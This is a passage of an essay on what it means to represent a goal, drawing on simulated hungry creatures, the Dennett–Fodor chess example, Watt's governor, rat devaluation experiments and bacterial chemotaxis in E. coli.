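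In a further experiment, the link between energy and the attraction of food started at a random positive or negative strength. Offspring inherited it with occasional small changes. The link ended up positive in the lines that survived, which Scheutz and Sloman took to show that the state deserved the name "hunger". With a negative link, the same energy reading would have made a starving creature less interested in food. So the reading varies from moment to moment, but a low reading works as hunger because of the link, which no creature can alter during its life.

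This suggests a way to reconcile the two texts. The reading represents at most how much energy the creature has or how far it has fallen short, not food, eating or having enough. It is related to those only through the wiring that connects it to movement. One can therefore accept the reading as a limiting case of representation, as the 2001 paper does, and still agree with the 2003 chapter that nothing encodes the need for food as something to be met.

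The drawback is that the reading fits the 2001 definition of a desire-like state rather badly, and counts as desire-like only because of how the creature uses it. It changes to match the creature's energy, as a fuel gauge follows the level in the tank, and a mismatch between the two would be a fault in the reading.

### Wiring that makes goals

In the energy-seeking creatures, the wiring turns a reading straight into movement. Sloman's *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), which defines a motive as a specification, describes wiring that produces motives instead. Certain perceptions or thoughts trigger a mechanism that adds a new motive to a store. Other mechanisms then select among the stored motives, look for ways to achieve them and start to act. The first mechanism may be as automatic as a blink, but it produces a specification, which, like any other motive,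 may never lead to action.

Sloman argued that a motive need not serve any reward. In his design, seeing a small moving thing, such as a leaf, simply triggers a kitten's motive to catch it. The kitten need not expect anything from success or have benefited from stalking before. Evolution could still favour this mechanism, because kittens that chased leaves became better hunters and left more descendants. That benefit explains why the mechanism exists, but the kitten represents only the leaf and catching it, and doesn't have to represent becoming a better hunter.

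If achieving any motive counts as a reward, so that catching the leaf is itself the reward, then the claim that all motives aim at reward is true by definition and doesn't explain why the kitten has this motive. A more interesting defence of the claim is that some signal in the kitten's brain strengthens whatever it did just before a catch. That may well be true, and it would explain how the kitten gets better at stalking and perhaps why it keeps it up. But it wouldn't show that the kitten wanted the signal when it first saw the leaf move. Sloman's argument shows that a system could acquire motives without rewards. Experiments are needed to find out how many of an actual kitten's motives arise this way.

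A system with such a mechanism forms goals as it goes along, so these goals are not hardwired. The claim that evolution has "wired in" a goal such as finding a mate is therefore ambiguous. Evolution might have wired in a stored description of a mate, a set of reflexes that tend to bring animals together, or a mechanism that makes an animal want a particular partner. All three may produce much the same behaviour.

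### The queen that comes out early

Some philosophers would say that we shouldn't focus so much on stored items, because an aim can be real even if nobody could find it by opening the system up. In the best-known example, from *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls hearing the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could plan to chase the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no rule or statement about bringing the queen out early. The tendency emerged from other things the program did.

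Suppose a chess program gives higher scores to positions in which its pieces have more possible moves. At the start of the game, the queen has none. After the pawn in front of the king advances two squares, the queen has four. If the opponent makes the matching pawn move and the queen then moves to the side edge of the board, it has thirteen. Bringing out a knight adds far fewer. The program will strongly favor early queen moves, although it only counts moves and has no rule specifically about queens.

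By Sloman's test, the program's tendency to move its queen early is a direct control state, because a programmer can't find it and delete it. She can reduce the weight that the program gives to the number of moves, but that will also change how it plays its bishops and rooks. She can also add a penalty for moving the queen early, but that adds a new item and doesn't remove an existing one.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed the example in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that mental processes are causal sequences of representations, and summed up one consequence as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, if a thought about the queen helps cause a move, something in the machine must explicitly represent what the thought is about. Dennett's program seems to be a counterexample, because it moves its queen early without such a representation.

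Fodor replied that the slogan applies to the things a process works on, not to the rules that govern the process. The program has to represent the positions on the board explicitly because its calculations operate on them, but it need not represent the rules it follows. If the machine never looks up a rule about the queen, then the thought that the queen should come out early is not an event in its workings, and an explicit representation of it would have no role. Some rules must be implicit, because a machine that had to look up every rule would need a further rule for applying each one and would never get started. Sloman had made much the same point about purposes in 1978.

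This reply is persuasive as far as it goes, and it fits the heaters well. The heater with a fixed cut-out follows the rule "off at 20°C" without representing it, while the computing heater works on a number that it represents. But an engineer can change whether a machine represents an aim by redesigning the machine, even if the aim stays the same. A programmer who likes the early queen moves might add an explicit rule favouring them. On Fodor's view, the program would then gain a thought about the queen that could cause its moves, even if it played exactly as before. Fodor would accept this, since his theory is about causes inside the machine, but the difference would not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next move.

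Dennett (1988) returns to the dispute in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, describing Fodor as holding that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Dennett agrees that people can't do without talk of beliefs and desires, but denies that this shows there are matching inner states. Fodor's theory requires inner items that can be true or satisfied and that have effects. Dennett asks what Fodor would make of someone who accepted such items but thought them too unlike beliefs and desires to support everyday psychology. The computing heater's 19°C might be such an item. The room can satisfy it, and it makes the heater switch on, but few people would conclude that the heater has desires.

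They also disagree about where content comes from, which bears more directly on wiring. As Dennett reports, Fodor thinks a state's connections to inputs, outputs and other states can make it a belief but do little to determine *which* belief it is. For Fodor, content depends mainly on a causal link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Dennett thinks this removes most of the value of explaining the mind by its functions. If Fodor is right, wiring that only functions as a goal has no content, because it contains no symbol to be linked to anything. If content depends largely on function, there is at least some reason to say that circuitry whose function is to keep a room at 20°C is about 20°C. Sloman explains what makes a state desire-like by its function, as Dennett might, but for a goal he also requires a separate item, as Fodor does.

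One could also reject the terms of the argument. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014) examines Fodor, Dennett and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, and concludes that it is a mistake to see the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology as mental states that produce people's actions. If Gall is right, failing to find a stored goal in the chess program would not be evidence for or against its wanting anything. The engineer could still ask whether the program contains a separate item for the queen, and the answer affects what she can change.

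### The governor of a steam engine

Fodor and Dennett at least agree that the chess program represents the board. Timothy van Gelder (1995) argued that James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed without representing anything. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that has two hinged arms with metal balls. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms partly close the valve and slow the engine, and falling arms open it and speed the engine up.

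Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the speed of the flywheel, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how much to change the steam pressure, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's device does the same job without any of these steps. Everything in it happens simultaneously and continuously. Van Gelder considered it a better model of the mind than a computer.

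Bechtel disagreed, arguing that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. For Bechtel, a representation stands in for something for a user. In the governor, the angle stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism is the user. The speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use.

Van Gelder had anticipated this idea and given four arguments against it. He argued that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word is unnecessary because those explanations rely on the arms registering the speed. Van Gelder also pointed out that a correlation between angle and speed would not alone make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, which is why his account includes a user. Van Gelder then denied that the two are even properly correlated, because the arms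 lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel thought the lag just makes the angle a slightly out-of-date representation. Van Gelder's main argument was that the angle and the speed continually determine each other, which makes representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply". Bechtel saw no reason why one thing could not stand in for another while also affecting it.

Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument, particularly about the lag, since a day-old newspaper is still a report. His standard is quite easy to meet, however. The spindle also carries the flywheel's speed to the arms, which use it, so perhaps the spindle's turning represents the speed too. Bechtel calls the governor a very low-level and not particularly interesting case.

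Both of them were arguing about the *actual* speed. If the arms represent it, they are the governor's counterpart of a belief. The question about goals concerns the desired speed, which appears as a separate item in the imaginary computational governor but has no obvious counterpart in Watt's. In the model that van Gelder used, the arms are steady when

(nω)² × cos θ = g / l

where ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms. With arms 30 centimetres long, the spindle turns about 65 times a minute when the arms are at 45°, and about 59 times when they are at 30°.

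None of these quantities is the desired speed. The engine settles at the speed where the valve lets in just enough steam for the load. If a light load needs the amount of steam that the valve admits when the arms are at 45°, the spindle will settle at 65 turns a minute. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms have to hang lower, and if they must drop to 30°, the spindle will settle at 59. The speed therefore depends on the load, which is not part of the governor, as well as on the governor's gearing, arms and linkage. To get 65 turns a minute under the heavier load, a mechanic would have to alter the linkage. Adding a screw for that adjustment would make the governor like the heater with a dial.

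## What does representing a goal add, and how can it be tested?

A steam engine can run at a steady speed without a stored target speed, and an eyelid can protect an eye without a stored description of an unharmed eye. If some animals do store goals, the goals must give them a benefit that wiring alone would not. Storing goals also requires extra brain tissue, which an animal has to grow and feed.

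### Uses for a stored goal

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz list several uses for an enduring state that stands for a need, including postponing action, comparing possible responses and weighing conflicting needs. A thirsty zebra that smells lions at a waterhole might wait until the lions leave, compare the waterhole with a river an hour's walk away, or drink anyway because its thirst outweighs the danger.

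An animal without a stored goal could behave in much the same way. Suppose the smell of lions simply blocks drinking. The zebra will keep away from the water while the smell lasts and return to drink when it fades, because its body still registers that it is short of water.

A stored goal makes a clearer difference when no present shortage could produce the behaviour. A hiker who isn't thirsty fills a bottle before crossing a dry plateau because she has worked out that she will need water later. She keeps the goal of filling the bottle while she looks for her boots. But reasoning can go wrong, so people also form goals that serve none of their needs or even harm them.

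### What hunger was worth to the simulated creatures

Scheutz and Sloman used simulated creatures to measure the value of something much simpler than the hiker's goal. Some of the creatures had a "hunger" that tied the attraction of food to their energy, while the plain ones did not. All the creatures used energy faster when they moved faster, and they died if they ran out of energy or touched a lethal object or another creature.

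Each environment had between 0 and 50 stationary lethal objects and the same number of moving ones. Scheutz and Sloman ran the simulation ten times in each environment, with 10,000 updates per run. Each run started with either five creatures of one kind or five of each kind. The table shows the average number alive at the end in four of the seven environments.

| Lethal objects of each type | Plain, kept apart | With hunger, kept apart | Plain, mixed | With hunger, mixed |
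|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Hunger helped in every environment. In the most dangerous one, the plain creatures could barely survive even without competitors. Their average of 1.6 survivors comes from one run in which 16 survived and nine in which none did.

When none of the creatures could reproduce, the plain ones did slightly better than those with hunger, so knowing its own energy level didn't seem to make a creature better at staying alive. Scheutz and Sloman's explanation for the advantage of hunger is that creatures with it spread out more, because food doesn't attract them when they are well fed. Their offspring then start life with fewer competitors nearby. This advantage shrank when food was scarce, since waiting to get hungry before looking for food is then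 a poor strategy.

The results changed when the creatures needed water as well as food. Creatures with both hunger and thirst beat the plain ones even without reproduction. The plain ones could hardly survive on their own, because always going for the nearest resource worked badly. Presumably thirst adjusted the attraction of water just as hunger adjusted the attraction of food. If so, these creatures could weigh conflicting needs, one of the uses on Sloman's list, by adding up a few numbers, without having to store anything that stood for having water or having food.

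Hunger was useful, but it did not evolve reliably. When the link between energy and the attraction of food started at a random strength, a working hunger evolved in five of the ten runs in the safest environment, but in only two of the ten with 30 lethal objects of each type. No creature with a random link survived in the two most dangerous environments, which were too dangerous for trial and error. Hunger did better when it could spread from a few individuals. In some runs, Scheutz and Sloman started with plain creatures whose offspring had a one in four chance of acquiring a hunger component, and the creatures with hunger usually replaced the plain ones completely.

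These experiments show the value of a desire-like state but not of a stored goal, since none of these creatures could postpone an aim or work out how to achieve it. Scheutz and Sloman had also begun to test creatures that could deliberate, and in many environments these did worse than the creatures that merely had hunger.

### Does evolution favour representing what an animal wants?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that there is good evolutionary reason for animals to represent the world but much less for them to represent what they want. Spurrett (2015) sets out and disputes this argument in *The Natural History of Desire*.

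Sterelny begins with a simple kind of control in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a puff of air, such as one made by a striking toad. This kind of control takes few resources and works well as long as the cue is reliable. But other animals can exploit it. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come.

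An animal can protect itself by using several cues at once. Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which judge an egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. Having more than one possible response also helps. An animal that notices a predator may flee, approach it, or carry on feeding while keeping watch. When many cues can produce an internal state and that state can contribute to many responses, the state is no longer tied to any particular behaviour. Sterelny calls this a decoupled representation, and thinks such states deserve to be called belief-like, at least in humans.

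Sterelny doubted that desires have a similar history. A cuckoo gains by misleading a warbler about its eggs, but no part of the warbler gains if its stomach sends its brain a false signal, because all its parts live or die together. Evolution should therefore make signals of bodily needs clear and reliable. A thirsty animal can act directly on its thirst, and a fixed ranking of drives can settle most conflicts between thirst and other needs. Sterelny asked what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks instead of on its thirst.

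By "preference" he meant motivation that depends on representing the outside world and that can guide reasoning about how to get what one wants. He agreed that preferences free an animal from acting on its immediate feelings, help it choose among many actions, and let it cope with needs its ancestors never had. But he thought that only hominids and perhaps a few other species have preferences, and that even people rely on simpler mechanisms for much of what they do.

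Spurrett replies that a signal can be unclear even if nothing gains from making it so. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature receptors are spread unevenly over the body, with about eight cold receptors for every warm one on the nose and almost no cold receptors on the lips. To tell whether the whole body is cold, the brain has to combine many signals, much as the warbler combines several facts about an egg.

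Spurrett also argues that an animal with perfect information about its needs might still not know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty animal can drink or eat, since almost all food contains water, but the best food may be close to a predator. A fixed ranking of drives handles such choices badly. He therefore expects some animals to evolve a general sensitivity to reward, so that they can learn which actions are rewarding.

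This seems a good objection to relying on fixed rankings, but it supports stored goals less than one might expect. Spurrett thinks a preference basically represents the reward that a situation or action brings. An animal could learn that digging in a certain place is worth a lot and digging elsewhere is worth little, without representing the roots it finds there. Spurrett thinks Sterelny was wrong to make reasoning about means and ends the test of a preference, but he agrees that few animals do much of it. So both could accept that goals in the strict sense are uncommon, and neither argument can show which animals have them.

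### Making a rat dislike its reward

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may have a habit, in which past rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Or it may have learned that pressing produces food, and press because it wants the food. Either kind of rat will press the lever eagerly, so we can't tell them apart just by watching, but they should behave differently if the food loses its value.

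Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this idea in a procedure now called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Separately, they let some of the rats eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group whose meals and illness had come at different times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

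No food can be given in the final stage, because otherwise a rat could press the lever, taste a disgusting pellet and stop, which would only show that unpleasant results weaken a habit. Without food, the rat has to rely on two things it learned separately: that pressing produced pellets, and that the pellets are now disgusting. A habit that links the sight of the lever to pressing contains neither fact, so a rat acting from habit should keep pressing as before.

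Illness might also have put the rats off doing anything in that box. Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s make this unlikely. He trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning pellets and the other a sugar solution. After he made one of the foods unpleasant, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. They must have learned which action produced which food, and not just that both were worth doing.

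### Criteria for belief and desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned such tests into a general standard in 1990. They held that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. If the action depends on such a belief, it should change when it no longer causes the outcome. Outcome devaluation tests for the desire by checking whether the action changes when the outcome loses its value.

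One way to test for the belief is to give an animal food only when it does *not* perform the action. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, which set it pecking again, and it repeated this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking prevented food, getting food by not pecking should have encouraged it to keep holding back.

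Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought the standard paid too little attention to evolution and to how animals live in the wild. Heyes and Dickinson replied that natural selection can fit a reflex to its usual surroundings so well that it looks like reasoning. To tell the two apart, researchers have to put the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold. This seems right, although it means the test can be unfair to animals that reason well about familiar things but not about unfamiliar ones such as levers.

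Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's mind. Heyes and Dickinson agreed. If an action doesn't change when an experimenter tries to alter a desire, the action may not depend on that desire, or the experimenter may have failed to alter it. For example, switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how much they work for a sugar solution, but only if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they go on working as before, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that they are acting out of habit.

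### Learning what food is worth

In 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine reported the same pattern with changes in hunger. Hungry rats trained to press for a food kept pressing after he reduced their hunger, unless they had already eaten that food when they were less hungry. Rats that had only eaten the food when full also did not press more when they became hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the first result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995).

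Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, call this process incentive learning. On their account, a rat has to learn what a food is worth to it in each state, hungry or full, by eating the food in that state, so hunger does not directly change the value the rat places on the result of its action.

Balleine found that the rats' visits to the food tray, unlike their lever presses, changed as soon as their hunger did, even if they had never eaten the food at that level of hunger. So the same rat could visit the tray as though it wanted the food and press the lever as though it didn't.

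Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether the effect of devaluing a reward depends on how close an action is to that reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. After a single session with sugar, they injected eight rats with lithium chloride immediately and another eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group. But they performed the first action just as often as the other group, even though its only use had been to make the second action produce sugar.

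In the next experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less often too. Before this, the rats had in effect kept starting a task whose reward had made them ill.

Balleine and colleagues consider two explanations. The first action may be linked to less prominent features of the sugar, which become unpleasant only when the rat tastes it again. Or two processes may be at work. Signals close to the reward, such as the sight of the second lever, may set off approach directly, and this process may respond at once to illness or a change in hunger. The earlier action may depend instead on a remembered value that only tasting can update. The second explanation has some independent support. For example, damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, removes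 the effect of such signals but leaves sensitivity to devaluation intact, while damage to another part does the reverse.

Two processes would also help explain a finding that seems to contradict incentive learning. The LessWrong post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses rats that had learned that a signal predicted extremely salty water, which they found disgusting. When experimenters deprived the rats of salt, they sought it immediately, though they had never tasted it while deprived. But they were responding to the signal and had not learned an action that produced salt. On Dickinson and Balleine's theory, signals can have this effect without that experience.

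### When does an action become a habit?

Early work with rats suggested that an action shifts from goal-directed to habitual control. Christopher Adams found in 1982 that after extensive training, rats kept pressing a lever even when he had devalued the food it delivered. This shift became the standard account of how a habit forms, but later results are mixed.

In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some, even after at least 100 training sessions. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022) also found that ten extra days of twice-daily training did not turn a sequence of actions into a habit. How often the reward comes may matter more than the amount of practice. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), extensively trained rats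 ignored devaluation if food had been available every 15 seconds on average, but not if every 90 seconds. However, the first schedule also gave them more food overall, which might explain the difference.

The evidence for people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by training and failed each time, including in two attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. Two other teams also found that extra training had no effect.

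Those two teams noticed that most participants hadn't adjusted their key presses at all, even after only one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, and some may have been saving it for later.

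To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one of the rewards by making it a loss. Among 107 students, those with three days of training were no more likely to act out of habit than those with one. Most students adjusted their key presses, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In a new analysis of the two earlier data sets, apparent habits were again more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly.

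Something similar may have happened with rats. Dickinson and colleagues found that after long training, eating the pellets when not hungry no longer reduced the rats' pressing. But pressing did fall in a later experiment that gave the rats more experience of eating the pellets when not hungry. The review *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) notes that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward. An experimenter who sees no change in behaviour has to show that the animal's preferences did change.

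People can still act from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but correctly when they had longer to prepare. This suggests that a person can have a goal and a habit at once, and that circumstances determine which one controls the movement.

### What the rat represents

Incentive learning suggests that a well-fed rat that keeps pressing for food has a more sophisticated mind than one that stops at once. Even a very simple mechanism can respond immediately to a change in hunger, as Scheutz and Sloman's creatures did when they lost interest in food as soon as their energy rose. A rat that keeps pressing until it has eaten the food on a full stomach must be relying on something other than its present need, probably a stored value.

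Two features of this value suggest that it is a representation. It can be wrong, since the rat may work for a food that it would barely eat. It can also change while the rest of what the rat has learned stays the same. After tasting the sugar again, the rat still has the information that its actions led to sugar, but no longer acts on that information. In Sloman's terms, the value looks like a mediated control state.

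It is less clear that the value is a goal. It is partly like a belief, because it records how good a food is and eating the food corrects it. It is also like a desire, because the rat uses it to decide whether to press. A goal has to specify a state to be produced, and a value alone doesn't. But Rescorla's rats must also have represented which food each action earned, because otherwise devaluing one food would have affected both actions or neither. A representation of getting pellets, together with a value that makes the rat act to get them, comes close to a goal.

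Devaluation doesn't test whether this representation lasts. Seeing the lever may remind the rat of pellets and how much it values them, which then leads it to press or not. If this happened afresh each time, the rat would pass the test without having a goal between presses. An experimenter could test for a lasting goal by interrupting the rat on its way to the lever, removing everything that might remind it of the food, and seeing whether it went back to looking for a way to get the food. The rat would also have to not be hungry at the time, because hunger alone could start a new search.

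## Does anything in a bacterium represent a goal?

Psychologists have to infer what is inside a rat from its behavior. Biologists can study the inside of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* much more directly, because they have identified the proteins that control its swimming and watched what happens when they remove or alter them. If *E. coli* has the goal of reaching food, something in this machinery should represent being near food as a state to bring about.

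### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, swims by rotating about six thin, helical filaments, each driven by a motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell jerks about in place, called a tumble, before running again in a more or less random direction. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) reports that runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

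Howard Berg and Douglas Brown recorded this pattern in 1972 by tracking single cells in three dimensions. *Chemotaxis 1* (Lecuit, 2021) reproduces one of their tracks, in which a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres, or roughly ten times its own length, a second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. Runs ended at random, so a run that had already lasted two seconds was as likely to end in the next second as a run that had just begun.

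The cell can't steer towards food. But a run that happens to take it towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine, tends to last longer than runs in other directions. This bias makes the cell drift slowly up the gradient. In a simulation that Berg describes, cells travelled up a gradient at only 8% of their swimming speed.

*E. coli* cells respond to particular molecules, not to nourishment as such. In a 1969 paper, Julius Adler showed that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it in large numbers. The bacteria also aren't attracted to glycerol, though they can live on it.

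### Comparing the present with the past

A bacterium would have difficulty detecting a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, according to calculations in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Macnab and Koshland, 1972). In a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell two micrometres long differ by one part in 10,000. At low concentrations there might be only about 60 molecules near each end, and that number would vary by chance by about eight, which would hide the difference due to the gradient.

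Alternatively, a cell could compare the concentration now with the concentration a little earlier, when it was somewhere else. Macnab and Koshland tested this in *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*, by changing the concentration of serine around the cells in about a fifth of a second. By the time they looked at the cells, the serine was evenly mixed, so both ends of every cell were in the same concentration. Cells that compared their two ends should have swum normally.

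When the serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly at first but swam normally again after 12 seconds. Mixing without changing the concentration had no effect. Two observers who did not know whether the serine had risen, fallen or stayed the same correctly identified all 15 cases. At steady concentrations, the cells swam at much the same speed whether there was no serine or a lot of it. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory", in the sense that they retain and use information about past events.

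Later experiments measured how far back the comparison reaches by giving *E. coli* very brief pulses of attractant. Each pulse affected the motors for about four seconds. Berg inferred that concentration counts positively over the past second and negatively over the three seconds before that, with equal total weight. A steady concentration therefore has no effect, however high it is.

In 1974, Berg and Brown tricked this system by using an enzyme to generate an attractant, glutamate, throughout the liquid, so that its concentration rose everywhere at once. There was no gradient to climb, but all the cells' runs got longer, whichever way they were swimming. When an enzyme slowly destroyed the attractant instead, the cells behaved as usual. This corrects Macnab and Koshland's conclusion, drawn from much more sudden changes, that swimming down a gradient makes cells tumble more. Berg says that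 cells ignore falls in concentration below a certain rate, so they climb a gradient mainly because their runs up it are longer.

### From the receptor to the motor

The cell's receptors are proteins in its membrane that bind particular chemicals. They are attached to CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that adds phosphate groups to proteins. CheA adds a phosphate group to itself and passes it to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. The cell therefore tumbles more when CheA is more active. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that attractant binding to the receptors makes CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

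Without a second, slower process, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could not respond to anything better. In this process, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, and it works faster when CheA passes phosphate to it. So when attractant makes CheA less active, CheB slows down, the methyl groups build up, and CheA's activity recovers.

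The number of methyl groups is the cell's short record of past concentration. It lags behind the present concentration, and CheA's activity depends on both. Berg reports that the negative part of the response to a pulse disappears in mutants that lack CheR and CheB, as one would expect if methylation carried the information about the more distant past.

### Why the activity returns to the same level

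In *E. coli*, the rate of tumbling returns almost exactly to where it was before the attractant arrived. A simple model shows how it can do this without any part of the cell measuring how far it has to go. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate R, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. CheB then removes them at a rate B × A, where A is CheA's activity and B is how fast CheB works. So

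change in methylation per second = R − B × A

Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens when

A = R / B

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this equation, so the activity settles at the same level whatever the concentration.

Suppose R is 0.1 and B is 0.2, in arbitrary units, so that the activity settles at 0.5. To follow a single response we also need a rule for how the attractant affects the activity. The simplest is that activity equals methylation minus the attractant's effect. If that effect suddenly increases from 1.0 to 1.3, this is what happens:

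| Moment | Effect of attractant | Methylation | Activity of CheA | Change in methylation per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Just after it | 1.3 | 1.50 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| 5 seconds later | 1.3 | 1.69 | 0.39 | +0.02 |
| 30 seconds later | 1.3 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

The activity ends where it began, while the methylation stays higher for as long as the attractant does.

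The result depends on both assumptions. CheR's rate must not depend on how many receptors are free to receive methyl groups, which is plausible because *E. coli* has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. And CheB must ignore inactive receptors. Biocircuits shows that if CheB worked on those too, the activity would settle at a different level for each concentration, unless the amounts of the enzymes happened to be exactly right for the change in question. (Its version of the model also allows for a limit on how fast CheB can work. This makes the formula for the final activity more complicated, but the concentration still drops out.)

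Under the model, changing the amount of CheR changes R, which should change the level at which activity settles, but activity should still return to that level after attractant is added. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this by engineering *E. coli* so that they could control how much CheR each cell made. Biocircuits read the following values off their graphs. As CheR rose from about 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal amount, the cells' usual tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second, and their adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1. Over the same range, the precision of adaptation, which is 1 when the tumbling rate returns exactly to its usual value, stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 and showed no trend. Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

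Exact adaptation is therefore an idealisation. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues point out in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* that biologists had generally assumed adaptation is precise but had made little effort to measure how precise it is or to find out when it fails.

### Looking for the goal

R/B is a set-point. Rewriting the right-hand side of the first equation as B × (R/B − A) makes it look like a comparison between a desired activity and the actual one, which might suggest that R/B is the bacterium's goal.

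But this feedback holds the activity of CheA steady, not the concentration of food. Once the cell has adapted, the activity is the same in a rich broth as in nearly pure water. When a cell is making steady progress up a gradient, its CheA activity is *below* the set-point, because the attractant keeps rising before methylation can catch up. A thermostat runs the heater until the room reaches the setting, whereas a bacterium whose activity has reached its set-point is, as far as its receptors can detect, making no progress up a gradient. Adaptation is more like the way a person's eyes adjust on coming indoors. The adjustment helps the person find their keys, but their goal is to find the keys, not to reach a particular sensitivity to light.

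R and B are the rates of two simultaneous chemical reactions, so R/B is not an item that the cell could store or remove. Nothing in the cell subtracts one activity from another. The enzymes jointly determine the set-point, just as the governor's gearing, arms and linkage jointly determine the speed of Watt's steam engine. Alon and colleagues could shift the set-point by changing the amount of CheR, much as a mechanic could alter the linkage, but cells with no CheR could not tumble.

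Methylation is a better candidate for a representation. It lasts for a while, it can change while the rest of the machinery stays the same, and it can be out of date. It also plays a part in something like a comparison, since the motors' behavior depends on how the present concentration differs from the one that methylation reflects. Could it be the target, like the setting on a thermostat's dial?

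If methylation represents anything, it represents recent conditions, and its direction of fit places it with beliefs because it changes to fit the world. When the concentration rises above the level that methylation reflects, CheR and CheB change the methylation until it matches the new level. The cell's swimming doesn't bring the concentration back down to the recorded level, and in a gradient it tends to take the cell further from that level.

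### Sloman's definitions applied to *E. coli*

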